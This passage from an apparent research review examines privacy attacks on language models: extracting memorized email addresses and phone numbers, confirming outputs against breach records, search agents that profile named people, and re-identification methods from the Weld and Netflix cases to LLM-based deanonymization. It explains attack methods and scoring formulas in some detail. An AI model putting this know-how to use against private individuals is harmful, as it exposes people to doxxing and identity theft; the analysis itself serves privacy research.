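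If a model correctly guesses Petra's work address, the attacker can write to her just as easily as if the model had memorized it. Mireshghallah and Li treat inference as a separate privacy problem. They classify incidents where a model repeats training data separately from those where it deduces something, such as a person's age or location, from other information. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) also rejects memorization as the test of privacy. It points out that people remember plenty of secrets and protect them by judging whether it is appropriate to share them with a particular person.

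The distinction still matters for deciding how much of a disclosure to attribute to the model. A phone number that the attacker couldn't have worked out is a much more serious disclosure than an email address that follows a naming rule. The remedies also differ. Removing Petra's details from the training data might stop a model from outputting her phone number, but it wouldn't stop the model from generating her email address using the naming rule.

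### How far the results apply to other models

Luo and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-J-6B with the Enron emails. The model completed 333 addresses, or 0.95 per cent. Overlap averaged 0.77 for the correct answers and 0.55 for the wrong ones, so the prompt explains the successes less well than it did for the multilingual models.

On the same model and email collection, *PII-Scope* reached 19.8 per cent, about 20 times the other study's rate, with a single query and 100 tokens of preceding text. The two studies tested different people, and differences in how often their addresses were repeated could explain much of the gap. Cues in the prompt can't explain every success, since Makhlouf and colleagues obtained hundreds of real addresses from the same model, GPT-J, by prompting it with a blank email header.

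The multilingual study also tested a fairly weak attacker, who accepted one answer per prompt and had no list of candidates. The models were not assistants, and the researchers excluded fine-tuning. In *PII-Scope*, 256 queries with only a name recovered 58.1 per cent of the email addresses after fine-tuning, compared with 14.0 per cent before. That study did not control for overlap, so better guessing may account for part of the increase.

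A cleaner way to separate memory from guessing is to train two models that differ only in whether they saw the personal details. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of models at 1 and 8 billion parameters. It inserts biographies with randomly drawn details into one model's training data but not the other's, repeating each biography up to 256 times. The details include nationalities, which a model might guess from a name, and random identifiers that it could not guess. Any advantage of the first model over the second must come from the inserted text.

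Researchers found that memorization depends on how often a detail appears relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once is easier to recover from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Commercial models train on far more text than that, which should weaken their memory of a detail that appears only a few times, though their larger size has the opposite effect. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer files loses most of the protection that a large training set gives.

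## What a confirmed detail adds to the records that confirmed it

If an attacker uses a breached record to confirm an email address that a model produced, the attacker already had the address in that record. The circularity objection is that the attacker could have skipped the model and read the breached file.

The objection holds for any detail that the record contains in full. Suppose a leaked customer file pairs Petra Quillfeather's name with her email address, and a model outputs the same pair. The attacker learns nothing new about Petra from the match, even if it helps to establish provenance. This makes the worked example of checking addresses against records seem less alarming, because the attacker's records already contained all 16 confirmed addresses. The other 11 real addresses would have been new to the attacker, but the records couldn't confirm them.

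The model therefore helps only if its output contains something that the record lacks.

### What an output can add to a record

Many breach files hold very little about each person. The list of 2 billion addresses described earlier consists of email addresses and passwords. If a model outputs Petra's name, email address, employer and phone number, an attacker can use that list to confirm only the email address. The employer and phone number would be new to the attacker but unconfirmed. With a more detailed file, the attacker could check more of the output, but less of it would be new.

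A match might also show which of several entries is current. If a data broker's file lists three home addresses for Petra and a model outputs the second, the attacker may conclude that she lives there. This inference is weak, because models are more likely to output details that occur often in their training data. An address that Petra used for ten years probably appears on more pages than the one she moved to last year, so the matching address may well be one she has left. The match is more useful if every entry in the file is older than the model's training data, or if the output includes a date. None of the extraction studies described so far tested whether models are more likely to output current details than outdated ones.

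The text around a detail can reveal more than the detail itself. A retailer's leaked file might contain Petra's email address, and a model's output might show the same address under a post in a forum for people with a particular illness. If the post is real, the attacker has learned something much more sensitive than an email address. But the model may have invented the post. GPT-2 once reproduced the Instagram biography of a pornography producer and then falsely described a fashion model as a pornography actress. A Norwegian man has complained that ChatGPT mixed true details about him with an invented crime. Records that confirm the true details in such outputs do not support the false claims.

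In all these cases the attacker has to trust a part of the output that the record doesn't cover. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the model produced the output.

### From a confirmed detail to the ones beside it

Suppose a model produces 1,000 contact blocks, each with a name, an email address and a phone number. It copied 50 of them whole from single web pages. On 40 of those pages both details are right, and on the other 10 both are out of date. The model assembled the remaining 950 blocks from separate pieces, with an email address that follows a common naming pattern and an invented phone number. These email addresses are right 20 per cent of the time. The phone numbers are right 1 per cent of the time, whether or not the email address is right. The attacker's records contain every correct email address and no wrong ones, but no phone numbers. (All these figures are invented.)

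| | Blocks | Email address confirmed | Phone number right before the check | Phone number right if email address confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied whole | 50 | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| Assembled | 950 | 190 | 1% | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 230 | 5% | 18% |

For the copied blocks, confirming the email address raises the chance that the phone number is right from 80 to 100 per cent, because the two details came from the same page and are right or wrong together. It doesn't change that chance for the assembled blocks, where the phone number was a separate guess.

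An attacker who can't tell the two kinds of block apart has to average over them:

P(phone right | email confirmed) = (40/230) × 1 + (190/230) × 0.01 ≈ 0.18.

Most of the confirmed email addresses come from assembled blocks, so the phone number beside a confirmed address is still wrong more than four times out of five.

A confirmed email address is better evidence for the phone number beside it if email addresses are hard to guess. If only 1 per cent of the assembled addresses were right, the records would confirm 9 or 10 of them instead of 190, and the phone number beside a confirmed address would be right about 81 per cent of the time. A second confirmed detail has a similar effect. Suppose each block in the original example also had a street address, which is right on the same 40 copied pages and in 1 per cent of the assembled blocks. If the records confirmed both addresses, the phone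 number would be right about 96 per cent of the time.

A confirmed detail therefore supports the details beside it only if it is good evidence that the model copied them together. Petra's email address is poor evidence of that because a model could have built it from her name. Even when a model does copy, it can recite the start of a page and invent the rest.

### Which kind of output models produce

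Most extraction studies, including the Enron test by Makhlouf and colleagues, checked one value at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about neighbouring details. Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text, probably including many copied blocks, but they did not report whether the details in each block belonged together.

Luo and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They searched their models' training data for passages that contained an email address, a phone number and exactly one person's name. In one test, they gave the models the name and email address from a passage and asked for the phone number. The largest model gave 12 correct answers across three wordings of the request, a success rate below 1 in 10,000. In all 12 cases, the email address revealed the digits.

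Given people's names, the same model produced 172 correct email addresses. It could complete only three of these from the original text. This suggests that a model asked about a person mostly assembles its answer, even if it can recite a page about somebody else. Larger models may connect details better.

An attacker who can see token probabilities could test the connection in another way. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes a definition of "linkable" leakage. Roughly, a model links a detail a₁ to other details a₂, …, aₙ about the same person if they make it more probable:

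Pr(a₁ | a₂, …, aₙ) > Pr(a₁).

If adding Petra's confirmed email address to the prompt makes a particular phone number more probable, the model may have learned the two together. But an email address that contained the phone number's digits would have the same effect.

### A model's memory compared with live search

An attacker with an incomplete record can also search the web for the missing details. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared what language models produce from memory with what they find by searching. They recruited 30 first authors from papers at a recent computer science conference. They gave each system only a person's name and main affiliation, then had people check every fact it returned.

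Some systems answered from memory and others could search the web. The researchers also built an agent, IcebergExplorer, which uses what it has found to plan further searches. Three doctoral students did the same task by hand. The table shows some of the results.

| Set-up | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, no search | 2.9 | 0% | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4o, no search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
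| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 3.3 | 7% | 24 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3 with search | 6.0 | 3% | 26 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| IcebergExplorer using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Without search, DeepSeek V3 returned an average of 2.9 web addresses and 2.9 facts per person, none of them correct. Search made a large difference for GPT-4o but hardly any for DeepSeek V3, so web access alone was not enough.

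The paper's summary states that the agent achieves over 90 per cent accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3 per person. In the main test, the cost figure comes from a Gemini 2.5 Pro run that took 21 minutes, and the time figure comes from a GPT-4o run that took about 5 minutes. A second test, on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds, supports the claims about speed and accuracy. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92 per cent of them correct. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent.

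The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models without search, which handled about 1,000 tokens per person, roughly one question and one answer, while the agent using Gemini handled 565,000. Repeated queries would probably have recovered more, as they did in *PII-Scope*. The result therefore shows what models recall about a person when asked directly, not the most an attacker could extract. Chen and colleagues also chose researchers as subjects because researchers have a large public record, which favours search. A large record should also favour recall from memory, but the models still recalled almost nothing correct.

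Search also makes hallucinations easier to detect. About 7 of the 96 facts that the Gemini agent found per person were wrong, but the agent also collected the pages it used, so an attacker can check the facts against those pages without a breach corpus.

Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70 per cent of the requests and Qwen3 Coder refused 97 per cent. None of the three refused when it could search and reason at length. Their refusals therefore blocked mostly wrong answers and did not stop the requests that could expose someone.

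The figures don't measure how easily the agent finds the details that thieves want most. Many of the facts it found concerned careers, achievements and online accounts. It found few or no facts in 2 of the 17 categories that people considered most sensitive, because people rarely post such information.

For ordinary people, a model's memory seems to add even less. When Staufer and Morehouse let members of the public test GPT-4o on their own names, it gave the right date of birth for 2 of 44 people and the right phone number for none of 4. It gave the right occupation for 2 of 30, although participants said the information was online in 25 of those 30 cases. Overall, 61 per cent of its answers were right for details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32 per cent for other details. A search would therefore often have found the details that GPT-4o got right. Staufer suggests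 that it failed because models tend to group rarely mentioned people together, which makes what is unique to each person harder to reproduce.

### Whether research overrates memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy researchers have concentrated on memorization while other threats are more urgent. They consider word-for-word leakage from web-scale training overrated, and note that much of the training text is already public. An agent with web access can gather scattered facts about a person for anyone who asks. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Some websites use a pet's name as a security question, so even this trivial fact can help a thief take over an account.

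Of 1,322 papers on AI privacy published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 48.4 per cent addressed leakage of training data and 0.2 per cent addressed the gathering of public facts about a person.

The first figure overstates the attention to memorization because its category also includes theft of whole models, inference of personal attributes, private training and machine unlearning. The second figure represents only two or three papers, too few to measure reliably. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to sort the papers, and it classified 96 per cent of a sample of 50 correctly. At that error rate, about 50 of the 1,322 papers would be in the wrong category. They also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where some work on this subject appears. The imbalance is probably real, but 48.4 to 0.2 is not a good estimate of its size. A count of papers also can't show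 which threat does more harm.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues is better evidence for their argument. If a person has a large public record, an attacker can learn far more from search than from prompting a model for memorized details. The Enron results partly support this, since the models recovered few email addresses except the most repeated ones. Search will also find a detail that is repeated across many public pages, but it may miss one that is repeated only within a single archive of messages.

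Mireshghallah and Li exempt fine-tuning from their criticism, and their title claims only that privacy is not *just* memorization. The evidence supports that claim better than it supports dismissing extraction altogether.

### Where search finds nothing

Extraction matters most for text that was never on the web. A search engine can't find a company's emails or customer files, but if the company fine-tunes a model on them, someone with access to the model may be able to recover parts of them.

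*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* measured this risk with the Enron emails. The experiment used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides. The researchers hid only the personal details in each email and had the model restore them. Fine-tuning on the emails raised the share of email addresses it restored exactly from 1.4 to 40.5 per cent, and the share of phone numbers from 0.3 to 28.9 per cent.

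These are upper bounds, because the model had the rest of the message. In a harder test, the fine-tuned model recovered 6.3 per cent of the email addresses with text from both sides and about 2 per cent with text from one side.

An attacker could have that much text from a leaked message with its contact details blacked out. The circularity objection fails then, because the model could supply details that the leaked record lacks. The attacker would still need another source to confirm them, since the model restored fewer than half of the missing details even in the easier test.

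Deleted pages are the other main exception. GPT-2 reproduced some text that was no longer on the web pages its developers had collected it from. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers get information about themselves removed from websites and from copies elsewhere. Removal stops a search from finding the information, but it doesn't change a model already trained on the page. An old breach corpus might then be useful to an attacker because it could confirm a detail that the live web no longer shows.

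It isn't clear how often this happens. Chen and colleagues report that AI tools on some platforms still produced phone numbers and other details after users had deleted the original posts, and they attribute this to the models' memory. But those tools can also search, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, caches, mirrors and archives keep copies of deleted pages. To test whether the details came from memory, researchers would have to switch search off and ask for details that no longer appear in any copy.

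## Re-identification cases: how well errors protected people before

Re-identification means working out whom a supposedly anonymous record describes, usually by comparing it with records that include names. Researchers have done this with hospital data, film ratings and online posts. In most of these cases, some of the data was missing, altered or guessed, so the cases give a rough idea of how much errors protect people when an attacker has other records to compare.

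### A governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data with the patients' names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of the city of Cambridge for $20. Both files listed date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Six people on the roll had the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney found the matching hospital record and sent it to his office.

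Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* reports Sweeney's finding that date of birth, sex and ZIP code together single out 87 per cent of Americans. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) cites a 2006 calculation by Philippe Golle that put the share at 63 per cent. Even at the lower figure, most Americans can be singled out, but more than one in three share all three details with somebody else.

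Barth-Jones's main objection is that the voter roll was incomplete. It listed 54,805 people in a city of about 99,000, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code, and the hospital record could have been that man's. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62 per cent, and Barth-Jones gives this as the chance that the match was right.

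That figure is too low because it doesn't account for the roll, which listed no other man in the ZIP code with Weld's birth date. Only an unregistered man could still have shared it. Barth-Jones estimates that 35 per cent of the city's adults were missing from the roll, which would be about 61 of the 173. The chance that none of those 61 shared Weld's birthday is about 85 per cent.

The doubt hardly mattered for Weld, because he had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. Barth-Jones argues that these facts were enough to identify his record without the voter roll. Ordinary residents had more protection. Barth-Jones estimates that only 29 per cent of the city's population were both on the roll and unique in their date of birth, sex and ZIP code, and most of them would not have been in the hospital data.

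The gaps in the roll therefore fully protected the people missing from it, at least against this method. For everyone else, the gaps only left some doubt about whether a match was right, and one more known fact could remove that doubt.

### Film ratings with wrong entries

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed everything except the ratings and their dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that people who knew all their own ratings could reliably find themselves in the data. Netflix had said they probably couldn't, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of that.

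Their attacker knows a few films that a subscriber has rated, along with the approximate ratings and dates, and may be mistaken about some of them. The attacker gives every record in the data a score:

Score = Σ wᵢ (e^(−|ρᵢ − ρᵢ′|/1.5) + e^(−|dᵢ − dᵢ′|/30)), where wᵢ = 1/log nᵢ.

The sum covers the films the attacker knows about. For film i, ρᵢ and dᵢ are the rating and date that the attacker believes, ρᵢ′ and dᵢ′ are those in the record, and nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. Dates are in days. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but the method needs them.)

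A film with exactly the right rating and date adds 2wᵢ to the score, where wᵢ is the film's weight. If the rating is off by one star and the date by two weeks, the film still adds 1.14wᵢ. Obscure films have more weight because two people are less likely to share one by coincidence. A film that 100 subscribers rated has 2.5 times the weight of one that 100,000 rated. A completely wrong entry adds almost nothing to the right record's score but doesn't subtract from it, whereas in Fellegi–Sunter linkage a field that disagrees normally counts against a match.

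The attacker accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise the method reports no match. Being able to report no match matters because most Netflix subscribers were not in the published data. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the rule by searching for a record, deleting it and searching again. The method usually found the record before the deletion and reported no match after it.

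| What the attacker knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| 2 ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be completely wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, of which 2 may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

When two ratings were not enough, they still narrowed the 480,189 subscribers to the equivalent of about eight equally likely candidates.

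A simplified example shows why so few facts are enough. Suppose a stranger's record agrees with any one of the attacker's facts one time in ten, independently of the others. About 48 of the 480,189 subscribers would then agree with four facts by chance, but the expected number who agree with eight is only 0.005. More generally, Narayanan and Shmatikov prove that the attacker needs at most about

m = (log N − log ε) / (−log(1 − δ))

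facts, where N is the number of records, ε is the acceptable chance of any false match, and 1 − δ is the largest share of facts on which a false match would agree. Because N appears only as a logarithm, a database ten times as large requires just one more fact in this example.

Netflix's own changes to the data gave almost no protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the published records of two acquaintances with their real rating histories and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. They argue that Netflix could not have altered the ratings much more without making them useless for the contest. The method therefore mostly overcame errors that the researchers had added to the attacker's knowledge, though it treats errors in the published data the same way.

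The results in the table come from simulations that took the attacker's facts from the subscriber's own record. For a more realistic test, the researchers took the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and looked for the same people in the Netflix data. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best candidates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was at most 2. Nobody confirmed the two identifications, though gaps that large would be very unlikely by chance. The test was too small to show how many people an attacker could find this way.

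### Guesses that were nearly all wrong

Most of the attacker's facts in the Netflix simulations were right, but in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) studied a case where almost every guess was wrong.

The American government used to assign nine-digit Social Security numbers by state and roughly in order, so people born in the same state at about the same time often had similar numbers. It also published the numbers of people who had died, to stop impostors from using them. Acquisti and Gross used that list to predict a person's number from their state and date of birth. They tested the method on more than half a million dead people, leaving out each person's own entry when predicting their number.

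| Success | Born 1973–1988 | Born 1989–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First five digits right on one guess | 7% | 44% |
| Whole number right within 10 guesses | about 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Whole number right within 100 guesses | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| Whole number right within 1,000 guesses | 0.8% | 8.5% |

The numbers of younger people were easier to predict because most babies born after 1988 received a number shortly after birth.

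An attacker who made up to 1,000 guesses for each person born between 1989 and 2003 would be right roughly once in 11,000 guesses. Such guesses are useful only if the attacker can check which ones are right. Acquisti and Gross say the danger depends on whether attackers can find services that confirm a number, and on how well those services detect and stop repeated attempts. Some checks also accepted a number with two wrong digits. Acquisti and Gross estimate that, with such a check, ten guesses could be enough for 9.2 per cent of the numbers issued after 1988, compared with about 0.1 per cent if every digit had to be right.

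The patterns also held for living people. Acquisti and Gross used the birth details that 621 students had posted on a social network to predict their Social Security numbers, then compared the predictions with the university's records. The procedure showed them only the overall accuracy. They predicted the first five digits correctly for 6.3 per cent of the students, most of whom were born in populous states before 1989. The rate was slightly lower than for dead people with similar birth details, perhaps because some students had posted false or inaccurate information.

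Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data* reported that a spokesman for the Social Security Administration called the suggestion that Acquisti had cracked the code "a dramatic exaggeration". The spokesman added that the agency would start assigning numbers at random the following year, for unrelated reasons. Random assignment removes the pattern from new numbers but doesn't protect people who already have numbers.

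Schneier (2009), in *Social Security Numbers are Not Random*, saw no new danger in the study, because the numbers were never secret and a thief who wanted a million of them would break into a database instead. That is a fair point about bulk theft, but it is less reassuring for someone whose number is not in any stolen database.

The social security number case is closer to language model output than the Netflix case, and model output can be a much better list of guesses. About 1 in 60 of the email addresses that GPT-Neo-1.3B produced in the Enron test were real, while 1 in 11,000 guesses at social security numbers was right. But the social security attack needs a way to check each guess against the person's real number. A match in a breach corpus is weaker evidence, because an address the model invented may belong to somebody else. Limits on attempts protect people from guesses sent to an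 online service, but not from an attacker who searches a stolen file.

### How often re-identification fails

Famous demonstrations can make re-identification look easier than it is, because researchers tend to attack weakly protected data and publish their successes. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) looked for every published attack that had identified real people, excluding attacks on genetic data, and found 14. On average the attackers identified 26 per cent of the records, but most of the studies were small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 48 per cent.

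The data's owner had followed an existing standard for removing identifying details in only two of the 14 cases. One of those two involved health data, and the attackers identified 13 in every 100,000 records. The main American standard lists 18 kinds of detail to remove, including names, full dates and most of the ZIP code. Sweeney's comparison with the voter roll would not work on data that met that standard.

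*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* repeats the 0.013 per cent figure. It adds that no published work describes a way to re-identify people when the data's owner gives only legitimate researchers access and prevents them from bringing in other data to match. This protection depends on keeping other data from the attacker, which isn't possible once criminals have copied and sold the records.

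The 0.013 per cent figure comes from a single study, and it reflects the effect of removing details rather than introducing errors. El Emam and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to show how well such standards work. They suspect that attacks with low success rates often go unpublished, but note that criminals have no reason to publish successful ones. They also had a commercial interest in the question. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that all four worked as consultants on removing identifying details from data, and that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics.

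El Emam and colleagues also argue that an attack has not succeeded until the attacker verifies the match. Several records may fit the same person, a record may contain mistakes, and the attacker's information may come from a different period. The same problems affect an attacker who checks model output against old breaches.

In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their Netflix study, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) argue that attacks only improve with time. They want data owners to have to prove that nobody can link a dataset to individuals, rather than critics having to prove that somebody can. They trace their central idea, that several weak facts together can identify a person, to early work on record linkage, including Fellegi and Sunter's. About 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person among everyone alive. They argue that blurring a few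 fields works for a short table of birth dates and postal codes, but not for data with hundreds of observations about each person.

The two sides are partly describing different data. The low success rate comes from health records with few usable details left, while the high rates come from long histories of individual behaviour. A language model's output about a private person is usually short, so it is more like the health records in this respect.

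### From tables to ordinary text

The Netflix method needs neat columns of ratings and dates, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is ordinary text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to extend the method to text. They started with facts and looked for the person, whereas Chen and colleagues' agent, described earlier, collected facts about a person whose name it already had.

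Their method has four steps:

- a model extracts identifying facts from a person's posts
- a search finds the candidates whose profiles are most similar in meaning
- a model compares the best candidates and chooses one or none
- a confidence score determines whether to accept the choice

To measure success, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. In one test they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and tried to find the right ones among about 89,000.

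With the confidence threshold set for 90 per cent precision, the method found about 55 per cent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for an adapted version of the Netflix method. At 99 per cent precision it still found 45 per cent. The study's summary reports higher recall, up to 68 per cent at 90 per cent precision. Recall falls as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test it was 90 per cent with 10 candidates and 68 per cent with 1,000, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would be about 45 per cent with a million.

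Another test is a better comparison with Netflix because it also used opinions about films. The researchers took 9,781 users of Reddit, a discussion site, and split each user's comments into two sets, one from a large film forum and the other from several smaller ones. A language model turned the comments into lists of films, estimated ratings and dates. The task was to match the two sets from each user.

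At 99 per cent precision, the adapted Netflix method found nobody and the new one found 2.8 per cent of users. At 90 per cent precision, the new method found 8.5 per cent of users overall, including 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These rates are far below the 99 per cent in the Netflix simulations. Nearly half of the Reddit users had mentioned only one film in both places, and most had never given a numerical rating, so the model had to estimate one from what they wrote. Missing and imprecise data therefore protected most of these users, and made the older method fail completely at that level of precision. People who had written a lot were much less protected.

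Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. They argue that the rate of false identifications should be similar for both groups.

In these tests every person had a match among the candidates. An attacker often won't know whether there is one, so the researchers also estimated what happens when matches are rare. If a share π of the people have a match, the precision is

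π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Among people who have a match, TPR is the share the method identifies correctly and FMR is the share it identifies wrongly. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. The researchers report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, the method can find about 9 per cent of those who do, at 90 per cent precision.

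The data are too limited to support that claim. Among a million people, 100 would have a match and the method would find 9 of them. To keep precision at 90 per cent, it could name only one wrong person among the other 999,900. But Lermen and colleagues tested only about 5,000 people without a match, so the estimate must be based on finding no false identifications among them. If the true rate were 2 in 10,000, that result would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. At that rate, there would be about 200 false identifications for every 9 correct ones, a precision of about 4 per cent.

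This weakness matters for hallucinated output because an invented person has no true match in any record. If most of the people a model describes don't exist, an attacker needs an extremely low rate of false matches to pick out the few real ones.

### Interviews with false details added

None of these studies deliberately gave the attacker mostly false facts. The closest test is in *AGENTDOXX*, where Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews around public information about real people. These people had identified themselves on a Reddit forum where members answer questions about their lives and work. A language model wrote each interview as a conversation about the person's use of AI at work, hinting at identifying details instead of stating them. Wen and Li then asked language models to name the person.

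They tested 15 configurations, meaning different models or the same model with different settings. The best five identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. They tested four of the models both with and without web search, and all four did better with it. Three open models identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people from memory alone, which is much better than models did in Chen and colleagues' test. Many of the people were journalists, film-makers, company founders and others with a public profile, so the result is weak evidence about private individuals.

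Search helped mostly by bringing up the right name. Once the name appeared in the results, the models identified the person 91 per cent of the time. But even the best configuration found the name for only 53 per cent of the interviews.

The models' confidence ratings also separated many of their right answers from their wrong ones. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those rated high or very high confidence. Without search, the reliability of these ratings depended on the model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gave high ratings to far fewer names, but more than 93 per cent of those were still right. For DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the share of "very high" answers that were right fell from 99 per cent with search to 55 per cent without it.

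Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one configuration had identified. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 configurations and the accuracy of Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

| Protection | Text changed | Average accuracy | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names of people, places and organizations masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
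| Names masked and text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Model told to protect privacy | none | 21.6% | 7.0% |

False details more than halved the average accuracy while changing less than 1 per cent of the text. They protected 44 of the 143 people from every configuration, but each of the other 99 was still identified by at least one. Some of the stronger models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still chose the person who fitted the other details. The Netflix score similarly tolerates errors, since a few wrong entries don't rule out a record that fits everything else.

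Many true details also remained in the interviews. Wen and Li tried to replace every known identifying detail, but they sometimes missed a passage that repeated the same fact in other words. The test therefore shows what happens when an attacker has a mixture of true and false facts, not when nearly everything is false.

Telling the model to protect privacy reduced average accuracy the most, but this depends on the model following the instruction, and an attacker can leave it out. The effect also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy fell from 96.5 per cent to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 42.7 to 47.6 per cent. Some models found the name but withheld it. In 37 per cent of the cases where a model named nobody, the right name had already appeared in its search results.

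Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews, which was much harder. The AI company Anthropic had published these interviews after removing identifying details. Wen and Li accepted a name only if repeated runs agreed on it, which left 43 names, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews. They could not confirm that those names were right because they did not know who the interviewees were.

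### When most of the facts are false

These cases suggest that the number of true details an attacker has matters more than the share of details that are true. Suppose a model outputs eight details about an unnamed person, and an attacker searches the records of a million people. Suppose each detail matches a stranger's record one time in 1,000, independently of the others, while the person's own record matches all the true details and none of the false ones.

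| True facts among the eight | Strangers expected to match at least as well |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 8,000 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.00007 |

If three of the model's eight facts are true, the right record will usually match more of the facts than any other record does. False facts make it more likely that a stranger will match equally well by chance. If the model gave 20 facts and only three were true, about one stranger would do so, and the attacker couldn't tell that stranger from the right person.

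In the Netflix simulations with eight ratings, at least six were right. Model output may contain far fewer true facts. If each of eight facts independently had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the minimum accuracy in those simulations, 99.6 per cent of outputs would have at least three true facts. Errors would then protect almost nobody against this kind of search. At 7.5 per cent, the share of GPT-J's email addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues could verify, only 1.8 per cent of outputs would have that many, so errors would protect most people.

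The true facts in model output are probably not spread so evenly, because a model that copies a passage usually gets several details right together. In the extreme case, 7.5 per cent of outputs would be entirely true and the rest entirely false. The attacker could then identify the people in all the true outputs, about four times as many as if the true facts were scattered at random. The rule that the best match must clearly beat the second-best would help the attacker discard the false outputs.

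Two other differences make hallucinated details harder to use than the errors in these studies. A date that is off by two weeks still helps identify the right Netflix record, but an invented phone number is usually not even close to the real one. Also, the facts in these studies nearly all described one person, whereas a model can combine true details about several people. The attacker might then find a record that closely matches three of the facts and wrongly conclude that the rest of the output describes the same person.

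## Planted false answers and mathematically bounded noise

Language models hallucinate by accident. A model may invent a phone number for someone whose number it never learned, yet give the right number for someone who badly needs it hidden. Engineers can also introduce falsehoods on purpose, by planting a chosen false answer or adding random noise whose effect they can calculate.

### Training a model to give a false answer

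Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, describe a tool that a developer could use when someone asks it to stop a model from disclosing their birth date, email address or home address. Whiteout doesn't try to delete the real detail. It trains the model to connect the person with a false one, in three steps:

- choose one false value
- have the model itself write about ten differently worded statements of that value
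- fine-tune the model on those statements in the ordinary way

The false birth date is a random valid date. The false email address uses a domain that doesn't exist, and automated postal checks confirm that the false home address doesn't exist either. If the address were real, the tool might send an attacker looking for a judge to somebody else's house.

To show that the problem is real, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including actors, politicians and federal judges. It gave a precise birth date every time, a consistent email address in 58 per cent of cases and a consistent home address in 54 per cent. The paper calls these leakage rates, but it doesn't report checking whether the email and home addresses were correct. Models can repeat the same wrong answer, so the two lower figures don't measure how often Llama revealed a person's real address.

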